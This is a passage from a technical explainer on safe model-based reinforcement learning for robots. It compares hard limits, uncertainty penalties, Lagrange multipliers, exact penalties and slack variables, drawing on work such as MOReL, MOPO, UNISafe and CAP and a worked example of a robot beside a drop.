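V − A − B − H ≤ P ≤ V + A + B

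| Term | Size | Where the gap comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2R/(1 − γ) × D | The model's distribution of starting states is off by D |
| B | 2γR/(1 − γ)² × α | Predictions on known pairs are off by up to α |
| H | 2R/(1 − γ) × E[γ^T] | The policy takes its first unknown action after T steps |

With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, values lie between −100 and 100. A is then 200D, which is small if the designer knows where drives start. B is 19,800α. The coefficient is so large because a prediction error can occur at any step of a rollout, and every later step may then be wrong. An α of 1% makes B 198 points, almost the whole range of possible values. Reducing B to 2 points requires an α of 0.01%, so a state should count as known only if the model's predictions there are very accurate.

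H depends on the *hitting time* T, the number of steps until the policy first takes an unknown action in the real world. If T is always 10, H is 181 points; at 100 it is 73, and at 500 it is 1.3. If the policy never takes an unknown action, T is infinite and H is zero.

The proof shows why H appears on only one side. It compares the same policy in the real world and in a pessimistic copy, with the same random outcomes in both. The two drives are identical until the first unknown action. From then on the copy earns −1 at every step, or −100 in total, while the real drive might earn as much as +100. The gap is therefore at most 200 points, discounted by γ^T. The other direction needs no allowance because HALT never gives more reward than the real world does.

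The right-hand inequality guards against model exploitation. However wrong the model is about clay, driving there cannot make a policy look much better than it is. The drawback appears in the left-hand inequality, since a policy that would do very well on clay may look terrible. As the data set grows, A and B shrink towards zero, but H remains if the best route crosses ground that the data never cover. Kidambi and colleagues prove that in the worst case no offline method can do much better than this.

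### A sharp border with a finite penalty

The theorem is about reward and does not guarantee that the policy will stay out of unknown states. MOReL sharply separates unknown states from known ones, but the penalty for entering an unknown state is finite, so a planner can still accept some risk of entering one in return for reward.

Suppose the robot can take a slow route worth 50 points or a faster one worth 60, with the same discount factor as before. On the faster route it may slide onto the clay right at the start, which leads to HALT and a penalty of 100κ points. If the chance of a slide is 5% and κ = 1, the faster route is worth 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 100 = 52 points, and the planner takes it. The planner chooses the slow route only if κ exceeds 1.4. That threshold rises to 9.4 if the chance of a slide is 1%, and to about 99 if it is 0.1%. If the slide would happen later, κ would have to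 be larger still, because the penalty is discounted. For any finite κ, some risks of entering unknown states are small or distant enough for the planner to accept. MOReL's bar is therefore a soft constraint by the definition used here, although a large κ makes it behave like a hard one for plans that are likely to enter unknown states soon.

Kidambi and colleagues tested an approximate version of the theory. Nobody can compute the distance from the true distribution, so their detector uses an ensemble of four networks and marks a state-action pair as unknown if any two networks disagree by more than a threshold. A rollout that crosses the threshold ends there with a single large penalty, equal to the lowest reward in the data minus 30 to 200 points. They tuned this penalty and the threshold by running policies in the real environment, which in their case was a simulator. Tuning them this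 way on a physical robot that works beside a drop would risk falls.

The benchmarks were simulated walking and hopping tasks. On three of the four, policies trained in the unaltered model could get worse quickly after a few hundred rounds of training, while policies trained with MOReL improved almost steadily. Data coverage mattered a great deal, as the hitting-time term suggests. For a four-legged walker, MOReL scored 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with data from random actions. These scores measure reward, so they show that MOReL limits model exploitation, but not how often it prevents a specific accident.

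### Filters that look ahead to failure

A *safety filter* checks each action that the planner proposes and substitutes a fallback action if the proposed one could lead to failure. This check does not depend on reward, so the filter replaces such an action however much reward the planner predicts for it.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such filters for robots that rely on cameras. In one task, the robot had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any, a constraint that is very hard to write as a distance from an obstacle. Their filter works inside a *latent world model*. An encoder network compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and a second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A classifier trained on images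 labelled by people or a simulator gives each latent state a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure is visible.

By the time a spill is visible, it is too late to prevent it. The filter therefore also has to recognise states from which failure is unavoidable, and control engineers call this calculation *reachability analysis*. It computes a safety value

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

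where z′ is the next latent state. Applied over and over, the formula gives the lowest margin that the robot will ever reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Suppose the robot on the path is 0.2 m from the edge, heading towards it, and needs 0.3 m to stop. Its present margin is +0.2 m, but even full braking ends 0.1 m beyond the edge, so its safety value is −0.1 m. An ordinary sum of margins could hide the fall behind many safe steps, whereas a minimum over time keeps it. In one simulated manipulation task, the classifier reported a failure at step 28, when two blocks had fallen over. The safety value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

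At each step the filter predicts the result of the proposed action. If the safety value of that result is above a small threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest safety value. Nakamura and colleagues can only approximate this value, by reinforcement learning on rollouts of the world model. In 50 simulated runs, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others. It knocked over a neighbouring block in 36% of runs without the filter and in 20% with it, and its rate of safe success rose from 64% to 80%.

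All of this relies on the world model. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfect solution would give assurance only within the robot's "representation of the world". Gaps in that representation can make the filter reject safe states or accept unsafe ones. When they trained a car's model on data without right turns, the filter wrongly treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid a collision. Accepting unsafe states is more dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulation in which a car drove into a hazard that was missing from the training data, and the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A fallback policy trained on such rollouts can learn to rely on the jump, which is another case of model exploitation, here by the component that is supposed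 to provide safety.

### UNISafe

Seo and colleagues address this with UNISafe, which adds the model's epistemic uncertainty u to the latent state. Any prediction with u above a threshold ε counts as a failure, on the same footing as a spill. The margin becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

which is negative if the classifier reports a failure or the uncertainty is too high. The failure set is thus the union of known failures and *out-of-distribution* predictions, meaning those for situations unlike the training data. Because the reachability calculation then runs on this combined set, the filter acts before the robot enters unknown territory, at the last point from which it can still stay out.

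UNISafe's formula also contains a constant κ, but its size matters much less than in MOReL. The margin is negative for the same states whether κ is 0.1 or 100. The same is true of the safety value if it is calculated exactly, because it is a minimum over margins, so a positive margin at one state can't offset a negative one at another. UNISafe's bar on unknown states is therefore hard in the sense of the first section, though it can still fail if the uncertainty estimate or the learned safety value is wrong.

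A planner has to measure how uncertain the prediction is, not just how unfamiliar the predicted state is. If a model wrongly predicts a jump to a safe place, the predicted state looks familiar, and only the combination of starting state and action is unusual. UNISafe therefore trains an ensemble of five or ten small networks alongside the world model, each predicting the next latent state as a normal distribution. It measures their disagreement with the *Jensen–Rényi divergence*, which is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the members' pooled predictions minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If all members predict the same wide distribution, the two entropies are equal and the divergence is zero, so the measure separates the model's lack of knowledge from randomness in the outcome.

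For two members that report the same scatter σ and whose means are d apart, the divergence used in UNISafe is

u = −log[ (1 + exp(−d²/4σ²)) / 2 ]

On gravel, two members might predict positions 0.02 m apart, each with a scatter of 0.2 m, which gives u = 0.001. On wet clay, they might predict positions 0.2 m apart, each with a scatter of 0.05 m, which gives u = 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two members. The robot's next position scatters more widely on gravel, but the filter rejects only the clay.

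*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) adopts the same uncertainty criterion for its safety filter, also to stop the fallback policy from exploiting model errors.

### What the threshold promises

Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε with the conformal quantiles of the previous section, applied to uncertainty scores instead of position errors. For the block task described below, they held out 100 trajectories and scored each one by the 95th percentile of its uncertainty values. With at least 95% probability, a new trajectory from the same source then has no more than 5% of its steps above the threshold. Because the uncertainty estimates are noisy, requiring every step to stay below the threshold pushed it so high that many unfamiliar predictions were classified as familiar.

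The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but not missed dangers, because the calibration uses no examples of unfamiliar situations. An unfamiliar prediction will pass if the ensemble happens to agree on it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) instead sets the threshold using held-out hazardous actions. This bounds the probability that the filter accepts a hazardous action, but not how many safe actions it refuses. For example, if the latent state doesn't distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one, the filter can block the dangerous one only by blocking both. The bound also requires calibration hazards that resemble those the robot will meet, and there are no such examples for a hazard that nobody has seen.

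A simulated car test shows how much depends on ε. The car had to keep out of strips along two sides of a square, and none of its 1,000 training trajectories entered them, so the filter could recognise the danger only by its unfamiliarity. Because the simulation is simple enough to solve exactly, Seo and colleagues could compare the filter's verdicts with the truth:

| Threshold | Unsafe states passed as safe | Safe states wrongly barred |
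|---|---|---|
| Lowered by 0.3 | 3% | 15% |
| As calibrated | 5% | 7% |
| Raised by 0.3 | 56% | 1% |

Raising the threshold is far more harmful here than lowering it. The calibrated value does well on both counts, but the calibration guarantee relates only to the right-hand column. The low rate of missed dangers is an empirical result for this car and its data.

### Blocks and a Jenga tower

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block ended up on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the filters on 3,000 trajectories, some safe and some unsafe, and ran each version from 1,000 random starts. They counted a run as incomplete if time ran out before it succeeded or failed.

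| | Safe success | Failure | Incomplete | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Filter blind to uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The filter that ignores uncertainty removes about a quarter of the failures, and UNISafe removes half. UNISafe also has the highest success rate, so barring unknown states did not lower overall performance in this task, even though more runs timed out. The last row comes from a variant that does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Its failure rate is about the same as UNISafe's (a gap of two points is within chance for 1,000 runs), but it leaves far more runs unfinished. The benefit of isolating epistemic uncertainty in this experiment was therefore that more runs completed the task.

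The results also depend on which policy the filter is applied to. With a policy that imitated human-style demonstrations, the failure rate was 44% without a filter, 51% with the blind filter and 15% with UNISafe. A filter that relies on a bad model can evidently increase failures. UNISafe's incompletion rate was 28%, and it raised the success rate only from 52% without a filter to 57%.

A failure rate of 15% or 20% means the ban is far from reliable. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for the system as a whole. The conformal guarantee covers only the detection of familiar predictions, while the safety value and the fallback policy are approximations from reinforcement learning. Predictions can be wrong even in familiar states. The method also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs.

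The hardware test used a robot arm and a Jenga tower. The training data consisted of 480 successful extractions, 90 collapses and 150 random movements without contact. Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had each brought the tower down. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the blind filter, even though the blind filter had a stricter safety threshold to make the comparison fair. UNISafe overrode 19% of the actions, and the blind filter overrode 8%.

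This is the strongest result in the paper, but every replayed sequence was a bad one. The test therefore measured how often the filter prevents a collapse, but not how often it interrupts good play, which a filter also has to avoid. The blocks were also in nearly the same arrangement each time.

When the fallback action is itself too uncertain, UNISafe stops the robot and asks for human help. In the Jenga task, the robot kept working when the target block changed colour, and stopped when the scene looked very different from the training images. This is a physical stop, whereas MOReL's HALT exists only inside the model, where it discourages a policy in advance. Stopping is safe for an arm that can hold still, but a robot driving at speed would need the kind of backup plan described in the previous section.

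### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

An uncertainty threshold bars harmless unfamiliar states along with harmful ones. If the robot has never driven on the firm grass on the far side of the path, its ensemble's predictions may disagree as much about grass as about clay, even though the grass leads away from the drop. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) criticize UNISafe for this, writing that it can keep a robot out of unseen regions even when entering them would violate no constraint.

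In one car simulation, the area outside the training square was unfamiliar but safe, and a car that had avoided the obstacle might end up there. Seo and colleagues switched off the uncertainty penalty outside the square so that the filter would not become too conservative. This required the car's true position, which the simulator supplied but a robot with only a camera would not have.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested UNISafe as a rival to their own filter. A simulated arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, while the researchers disturbed the world model by changing its time step or feeding it outdated images. UNISafe had the fewest failures of all the methods under these disturbances, but it often left the task unfinished. The uncertainty kept crossing the threshold, the fallback policy kept taking over, and the arm stalled in unfamiliar states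 from which it could not recover. The false-alarm guarantee is no help at that point, because it covers only trajectories like those in the training data. (The paper also reports the opposite error, an ensemble that stayed confident while it was wrong, which a later section takes up.)

Both groups of critics propose adjusting the filter's caution during operation, based on recent prediction errors. Huriot and colleagues move the threshold for switching to the fallback, and Cao and Bansal judge each action by the worst outcome within a range that widens as prediction errors grow. A robot with such a filter can enter new territory and stay there if the predictions prove accurate. But the filter detects a wrong prediction only after the robot has acted on it, so this approach, like replanning, works only if the robot can survive the first error. Cao and Bansal themselves describe their method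 as reactive.

Seo and colleagues present uncertainty as a proxy for unseen hazards, so they don't need to claim that every unfamiliar state is dangerous. They argue that measuring only epistemic uncertainty and calibrating the threshold keeps unnecessary interventions few, and that more data will shrink the barred region. A further car experiment supports the last point. They added random trajectories, some ending in crashes, to 1,000 expert ones that always stayed safe. With no random trajectories, UNISafe averaged 84% accuracy across safe and unsafe states, while the blind filter averaged 50%, no better than guessing. With 500 or more, both reached 97%.

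That experiment also suggests when the proxy is a good one. The experts had avoided the unsafe states on purpose, so the gap in the data lay exactly where the danger was. Similarly, if the robot's logs come from people who drove along this path every day and always kept off the clay, their avoidance is evidence that the clay is dangerous, and barring the robot from it is reasonable. If the logs contain no grass merely because nobody had a reason to drive there, the gap is weak evidence of danger, and barring the robot mostly deprives it of a usable route. The ensemble's disagreement can be the same in both cases, so the designer has to find out from another source why the data are missing.

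## Is it as safe to charge for uncertainty as to forbid it?

A designer can penalize the robot for entering unfamiliar ground instead of forbidding it. The planner then loses points at every step where its model is uncertain, but it can still choose a plan with such steps if the plan gains more elsewhere. The robot could cross the unfamiliar grass when that saves enough time, and for a large enough gain it would also cross the clay. This penalty is a soft constraint, and its safety depends on how large the designer makes it and which gains can offset it.

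### Subtracting uncertainty from reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, developed this idea for offline reinforcement learning at about the same time as MOReL appeared. Their algorithm trains a policy inside a learned model, but replaces the reward r at each step with

r − λu

Here u is an upper bound on the model's error for the current state and action, and λ is the penalty per unit of error. MOReL's HALT state ends a rollout at the first unknown step. MOPO penalizes the step and continues, so its policy can cross a short uncertain stretch and return to familiar states.

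If λ is high enough, a policy's penalised value in the model never exceeds its true value. To prove this, Yu and colleagues consider a drive that follows the model for the first j steps and the real world from then on. With j = 0 the whole drive is real, and as j grows it becomes entirely simulated. Raising j by one changes the source of a single transition from the world to the model. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, so the value of any state lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). If the predicted and true distributions of the next state differ by at most u in total variation, replacing one with the other changes the value at that step by at most γu/(1 − γ). Adding up these changes over all steps, with the usual discounting, gives

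true value ≥ penalised value in the model, for λ = γ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an error bound of 1% carries a penalty of 0.99 points, almost the largest reward a step can give. The penalty is this large because, in the worst case, a single wrong prediction could replace the best possible future with the worst.

The charge can also lead the planner to pass over good policies, and the paper bounds this loss. The policy that MOPO finds is worse than any other policy by at most 2λ times the discounted sum of u over the other policy's rollouts in the model. If that sum is 0.1, the loss is at most 19.8 points out of a possible 100.

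Both results need a u that really bounds the model's error, and MOPO doesn't have one. It uses the largest standard deviation that any member of its ensemble reports, which mixes randomness in the world with lack of knowledge. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave λ for the user to tune. (A later section examines how well such estimates track the true error.)

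They also measured what happens without the penalty. Two of their four tests were standard benchmarks. In the other two, the policy had to do something new with old data: a simulated half-cheetah had to jump using data from running, and a four-legged "ant" had to run at an angle of 30° using data from running straight ahead. The average total rewards over six runs were:

| Task | No penalty | With penalty |
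|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, running (benchmark) | 6,409 | 6,406 |
| Two-legged walker (benchmark) | 1,421 | 1,916 |
| Half-cheetah, jumping | −981 | 4,017 |
| Ant, running at an angle | 19 | 2,531 |

The penalty mattered most where the policy had to reach states outside its data. The ant task gives the clearest result, because the unpenalised runs on the jumping task varied so widely (standard deviation 5,625) that their average is a poor guide to a typical run. The ant's policy also beat the best score in its data, 2,312. A penalty can therefore let a policy enter unfamiliar states when doing so raises its reward, but this has limits, since the same method failed when the ant had to run at 60° or 90°.

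Penalties of this kind are still in use. *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) weights simulated steps by the model's confidence in them, and the planner in Thomas Evers's 2026 master's thesis at Delft lowers its value estimates where its models disagree.

### The same robot under a price and under a ban

MOPO's results concern reward. The robot beside the drop shows what a price does to the risk of an accident. Suppose every metre of safety margin m costs c, because a wider margin means a slower route, and the designer charges λ for a fall. The planner then minimises

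c·m + λ·P(fall)

As before, P(fall) is the chance that a standard normal variable lies below −m/σ. Widening the margin reduces this chance at a rate of φ(m/σ)/σ per metre, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. At the best margin, one more centimetre costs exactly as much as it saves:

c = λ·φ(m/σ)/σ, which gives φ(m/σ) = cσ/λ

The designer wants this rule to match a 1% limit on wet clay, where σ = 0.2 m. The 1% margin is 2.33 standard deviations, and the bell curve has a height of 0.0267 there, so λ must be 0.2c/0.0267, or about 7.5c. The planner then keeps 0.47 m from the edge, as it would under the hard limit.

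Now σ doubles to 0.4 m and the price stays the same. The balance requires a height of 0.4/7.5 = 0.053, which the curve reaches at 2.01 standard deviations. The margin is therefore 2.01 × 0.4 = 0.80 m, and the risk of a fall is 2.2%. The hard limit still requires 2.33 standard deviations, so it sets a margin of 0.93 m and holds the risk at 1%. Other values of σ show the same pattern:

| σ (m) | Margin at the fixed price (m) | Risk at that margin | Margin under the 1% limit (m) |
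|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.2% | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 1.0% | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 2.2% | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 2.9% | 1.16 (wider than the path) |

When σ is larger, the same reduction in risk takes a wider margin, so the planner reduces risk less. On open ground, where nothing limits the margin, it peaks at 1.8 m when σ is also 1.8 m, then shrinks as σ grows. Once σ reaches about 3 m, the planner keeps no margin, because no margin would reduce the risk enough to be worthwhile. A planner with a fixed penalty for risk can therefore leave the least margin where its predictions are worst.

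This behaviour is correct if λ matches the actual harm of a fall. If a fall were only as bad as a 7.5 m detour (λ = 7.5c), the planner should accept more risk when avoiding it gets harder. But wrecking the robot is probably far worse than that. At λ = 1,000c, the planner would keep 0.78 m from the edge on clay, with a risk of about one in 20,000. A penalty fitted to a risk limit at a single value of σ doesn't reliably keep the risk tolerable at other values, and it doesn't properly reflect how bad a fall would be.

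### Prices that adjust until the limit is met

To hold the risk at 1%, the price has to change with the uncertainty. At σ = 0.4 m it would have to be 15c. The price at which a planner that is free to trade ends up exactly at the limit is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. An algorithm can find it by trial and error:

new λ = λ + α(measured risk − limit), but never below zero

Suppose α is 2.5c per percentage point. With a penalty of 7.5c, the risk is 2.2%, so the first update raises the penalty to 10.6c and cuts the risk to 1.5%. The second raises it to 11.8c and cuts the risk to 1.3%. The penalty eventually settles at 15c, where the margin is 0.93 m.

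Until then, the robot exceeds its risk limit. That is harmless if all the updates happen inside a model, but an algorithm that measures risk on real drives learns the penalty from real falls. It also learns slowly, because in 100 drives the robot would fall about twice at a risk of 2.2% and once at 1%, a difference too small to detect reliably.

Duality theory describes when a suitable price exists. If the problem is convex, which roughly means that each further reduction in risk costs more than the last, and at least one plan stays strictly within the limit, some price gives the same solution as the limit. The margin problem above is of this kind, but a choice between separate routes may not be:

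| Route | Time (s) | Risk of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Long detour | 100 | 0.2% |
| Middle of the path | 95 | 0.9% |
| Along the edge | 60 | 3.0% |

Under a hard 1% limit, the robot takes the middle route. No penalty per percentage point of risk leads to that choice, because the edge route has the lowest total of time and penalty below 14.3 s per point, and the detour has the lowest above it. An adaptive penalty would hover around 14.3 s, so the robot would take the edge on some drives and the detour on the rest. If it takes the edge on 29% of drives, its average risk is exactly 1% and its average time is 89 s, which is faster than the middle route. This satisfies the budget of a constrained Markov decision process, because that budget applies to the average. But on those 29% of drives, the robot runs three times the risk that the designer had in mind.

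MUARL, the planner in *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is a current example of adaptive penalties. It samples action sequences, scores them in a latent world model, and penalizes each one for predicted safety cost and model uncertainty, with a separate adaptive multiplier for each penalty. A single network estimates both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in one pass, which keeps the extra computation modest. On simulated navigation benchmarks, MUARL met its safety limits more often than the alternatives, with lower total cost and competitive task performance. However, while its multipliers are still too low, a plan's predicted reward can outweigh both penalties.

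### Charging uncertainty to the safety budget

A designer can prevent such outbidding by making the planner pay for uncertainty out of its safety budget, where reward doesn't count. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called CAP:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C + κU] ≤ d

U is the model's uncertainty added up over the rollout, and κ converts it into cost. Suppose the budget allows a 1% risk of falling, and a route across clay has a predicted risk of 0.4%. If uncertainty adds another 0.8 percentage points, the total is 1.2% and the planner rejects the route, however much time it saves. The constraint is therefore hard in the sense of the first section, even though it includes a penalty for uncertainty. The robot can still cross an uncertain stretch if the rest of the route uses little of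 the budget.

The guarantee follows from the same argument as MOPO's, with cost in place of reward. If the added penalty covers the model's error, a policy's true cost is never higher than its inflated cost, so any policy whose inflated cost is within the budget is also within it in reality. For problems with finitely many states, Ma and colleagues give an explicit uncertainty term that shrinks as the robot tries a state-action pair more often. For an 8 × 8 grid with four actions and 95% confidence, the term is 8.9/√n after n tries. Total variation is at most 1, so the term is uninformative about a pair until the robot has tried it 80 times. Bounding the error at 10% takes about 8,000 tries. Ma and colleagues concede that a penalty of this size may leave no admissible policy.

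In practice, therefore, CAP uses a smaller term and adjusts κ from experience:

new κ = κ + α(observed cost − limit), but never below zero

This resembles the update of a Lagrange multiplier, except that a multiplier sets how heavily harm is penalized, whereas κ sets how much the planner allows for errors in its model. If the robot actually causes less harm than the limit allows, the planner can reduce that allowance and choose less cautious plans.

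Ma and colleagues first tested CAP on 100 random grid worlds of that size, solving the planning problem exactly. None of CAP's policies broke the cost limit at any point in training, and the final ones were close to the best possible. With κ fixed, violations kept accumulating even though the average cost across the 100 worlds was below the limit from the second round on, because the same κ was too low in some worlds and needlessly high in others.

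Their larger tests compared CAP with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that learns without a model and adjusts a price on cost. In one, a half-cheetah had to run without exceeding a speed limit. In the other, a car had to drive around a track, using camera-like images, without ever skidding:

| Task and method | Training episodes | Final reward | Final cost | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
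| Half-cheetah (limit 152), CAP | 100 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 |
| Half-cheetah (limit 152), PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 1,437 | 151 | 108 |
| Car (limit 0), CAP | 200 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |
| Car (limit 0), PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101 |

CAP's half-cheetah result is impressive. It reached the same reward as PPO-Lagrangian in a tenth of the episodes and broke the limit in under 2% of them, against 11% for PPO-Lagrangian. CAP did less well with the car, which skidded in nearly half of the training episodes and still had a final cost above zero. PPO-Lagrangian skidded about as often in its first 200 episodes, then avoided skids by barely driving, which earned less reward than random actions would. FOCOPS, another method without a model, drove as well as CAP after 1,000 episodes but broke the limit in 581 of them.

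A limit of zero skids is a severe test, since almost any exploration breaks it. Still, the result shows a weakness of tuning κ from real costs, because κ rises only after something has gone wrong. For the robot beside the drop, that would mean a fall. The designer could instead count near misses as costs, such as every second within 0.2 m of the edge, so that κ responds to events the robot survives.

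### Penalties that reproduce a hard limit

The prices on the robot's risk so far apply to all of it, including risk below the limit. A penalty that charges only for the excess can reproduce a hard constraint exactly. Suppose the limit requires a margin of zσ, and the designer charges ρ for every metre by which the plan falls short:

c·m + ρ·max(0, zσ − m)

Cutting the margin by a metre lowers the planner's objective by c, but below zσ it also adds a penalty of ρ. If ρ is greater than c, going below zσ always raises the objective. The planner therefore keeps exactly the required margin, which is 0.47 m when σ is 0.2 m and 0.93 m when σ is 0.4 m, with no change to ρ.

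Control engineers call this an *exact penalty*. The standard reference for its use in planning is Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*. The general rule is that the weight must exceed the Lagrange multiplier of the hard constraint, and *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) gives a short proof. Let f be a plan's cost, g the amount by which it violates the limit (negative if it stays within it), and f* the cost of the best admissible plan. By assumption there is a multiplier λ* such that f + λ*g is at least f* for every plan. Now take a plan that breaks the limit, so that g is positive. With a weight μ above λ*, its penalised cost is

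f + μg > f + λ*g ≥ f*

Every plan that breaks the limit therefore scores worse than the best admissible plan. The assumption holds for well-behaved convex problems, and *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) uses the result in that setting. An exact penalty can also work for other problems. In the example with three routes, no ordinary penalty on risk makes the planner choose the middle of the path, but a penalty on only the risk above 1% does if it exceeds 17.5 s per percentage point, because the edge route is 35 s faster than the middle and two points over the limit.

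The penalty works because it has a sharp corner at the limit, where its slope jumps from zero to ρ per metre. Many designers prefer to square the shortfall, since smooth functions are easier to optimise. But with a squared penalty, the first centimetre of shortfall adds almost nothing to the objective, so the planner always accepts some. For the robot, the shortfall is c/(2ρ). With ρ = 10c it is 5 cm, which raises the risk at σ = 0.4 m from 1% to 1.4%. *Efficient Computation of Feedback Control for Constrained Systems* (2018) shows on a simple example that the solutions approach the hard-constrained one as the penalty weight grows. It also notes that an approximate constraint may be good enough when the model is itself approximate.

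Even a sharp penalty fails if its weight is too low in some states. Suppose the designer penalizes excess probability instead of missing metres. The multiplier is then 7.5c at σ = 0.2 m and 15c at σ = 0.4 m. A weight of 10c is exact on the clay, but at σ = 0.4 m the planner chooses a margin of 0.86 m with a risk of 1.6%, although a plan with a 1% risk exists. The weight has to exceed the largest multiplier over all states the planner might encounter. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015), which softens chance constraints in this way, notes that this maximum is hard to compute and that the designer may have to use a conservative bound. An enormous weight also has drawbacks, as *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* shows with an example.

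Calling a method "soft" because its formula contains a penalty can therefore be misleading. A penalty with a sharp corner at the limit and a large enough weight enforces the limit whenever some plan can meet it. SOOPER, a safe exploration method described in a later section, also uses a penalty to enforce a hard budget.

### When no plan is admissible

A hard limit and an exact penalty give different results when no plan meets the limit. Suppose a gust pushes the robot to 0.2 m from the edge, while its required margin is 0.47 m. Every plan starts from there, so every plan breaks the constraint. A solver with a hard constraint returns nothing when the robot most needs a command, whereas a solver with a penalty still returns a plan.

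Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, address this problem for safety filters that plan ahead. At each step, such a filter searches for a sequence of actions that begins as close as possible to the proposed action, respects all constraints and ends in a known safe set. For states from which no such sequence exists, the remedy is to add *slack variables*, which measure how far the plan may exceed its limit at each step. The robot's constraint at step i becomes

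distance from the edge ≥ 0.47 m − ξᵢ, with ξᵢ ≥ 0

The filter first finds the smallest total slack for which a plan exists, without considering the task. It then fixes the slack at those values and looks for the plan whose first action is closest to the proposed one. Limits on steering and braking stay hard in both stages because they are physical. If a plan without violations exists, the smallest slack is zero and the filter acts exactly like a hard one. If none exists, the filter allows the smallest violation it can find and never accepts a larger one to improve performance on the task.

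This simple version always produces a command, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will get back to safety. One step later, the rest of the old plan may need just as much slack as before, so the total slack may never fall. Wabersich and Zeilinger solve this by making the limits slightly stricter for later steps of the plan. Say the limit tightens by 1 cm per step. A predicted state that needs 5 cm of slack at step 3 then needs only 4 cm once it moves up to step 2, and the total shrinks from one plan to the next. They also add a heavily weighted term that has the same effect for plans whose last state lies outside the safe set. This term uses a *control barrier function*, which is zero or negative inside the set. Outside the set, some available action can always lower the function's value.

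They prove that, with both changes, the system converges back to the states that need no slack if it starts within a region around them. The proof assumes that the model is exact and that no further disturbance arrives during the recovery. It also assumes that recovery is still possible after the violation. The robot can recover from 0.2 m, but not from beyond the edge, where slack would only let the solver produce a physically impossible plan. The designer should therefore allow slack on the margin but not on the edge itself.

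### Soft in training, hard in use

Slack penalties also help when a neural network has to learn from a planner. In *Learning Soft Constrained MPC Value Functions*, Chatzikiriakos, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) train a network to predict the lowest total cost achievable from each state, so that a small onboard computer can choose actions without solving the full planning problem. Under hard constraints, this total does not reflect violations, so a controller that relies on it may break the limits. Slack penalties raise the total for dangerous states. Tightening the constraints slightly then compensates for the network's errors, if they are small enough. In *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2025) build on the same formulation and point out that it also lets them collect training data from states outside the hard limits.

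Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion*, treat the same constraints as soft during training and hard during operation. Their planner controls a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid and must respect joint limits, keep the feet apart and keep the robot's weight over its soles. They improve the planner's model and objective by replaying recorded actions in the model and comparing the predicted total cost with the robot's actual total cost. Because the model is imperfect, a replay can violate a constraint even if the recorded motion did not. A hard constraint would make such recordings useless for training, so Cai and colleagues add a squared penalty for the violation instead.

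In six trials with pushes from the side and a twist, the trained planner settled in an average of 0.037 s after the pushes, compared with 0.053 s for a hand-tuned version, and its peak error was 5% smaller. Both planners used the same hard constraints, so the comparison measures the benefit of training, not of the constraints. The experiment also doesn't show what the robot would do if a harder push left its planner with no admissible plan. A squared penalty is fine in training, where it is only used to score recorded motions, but it would allow small violations if the planner used it to choose actions.

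### Which to choose

The choice depends first on what happens if the planner finds no plan. A hard limit suits a robot that can safely stop, but a robot that can't, such as a walking humanoid, also needs a backup plan or slack variables that take priority over the task.

The answer also depends on whether the harm has a meaningful price. Worn tyres and scraped paint do, so a fixed charge suits them better than a limit, because it lets the planner accept more wear when it is hard to avoid and less when it is easy. For a fall that destroys the robot or injures someone below, few designers could defend a charge such as 7.5c, and a limit on the probability is easier to justify and check.

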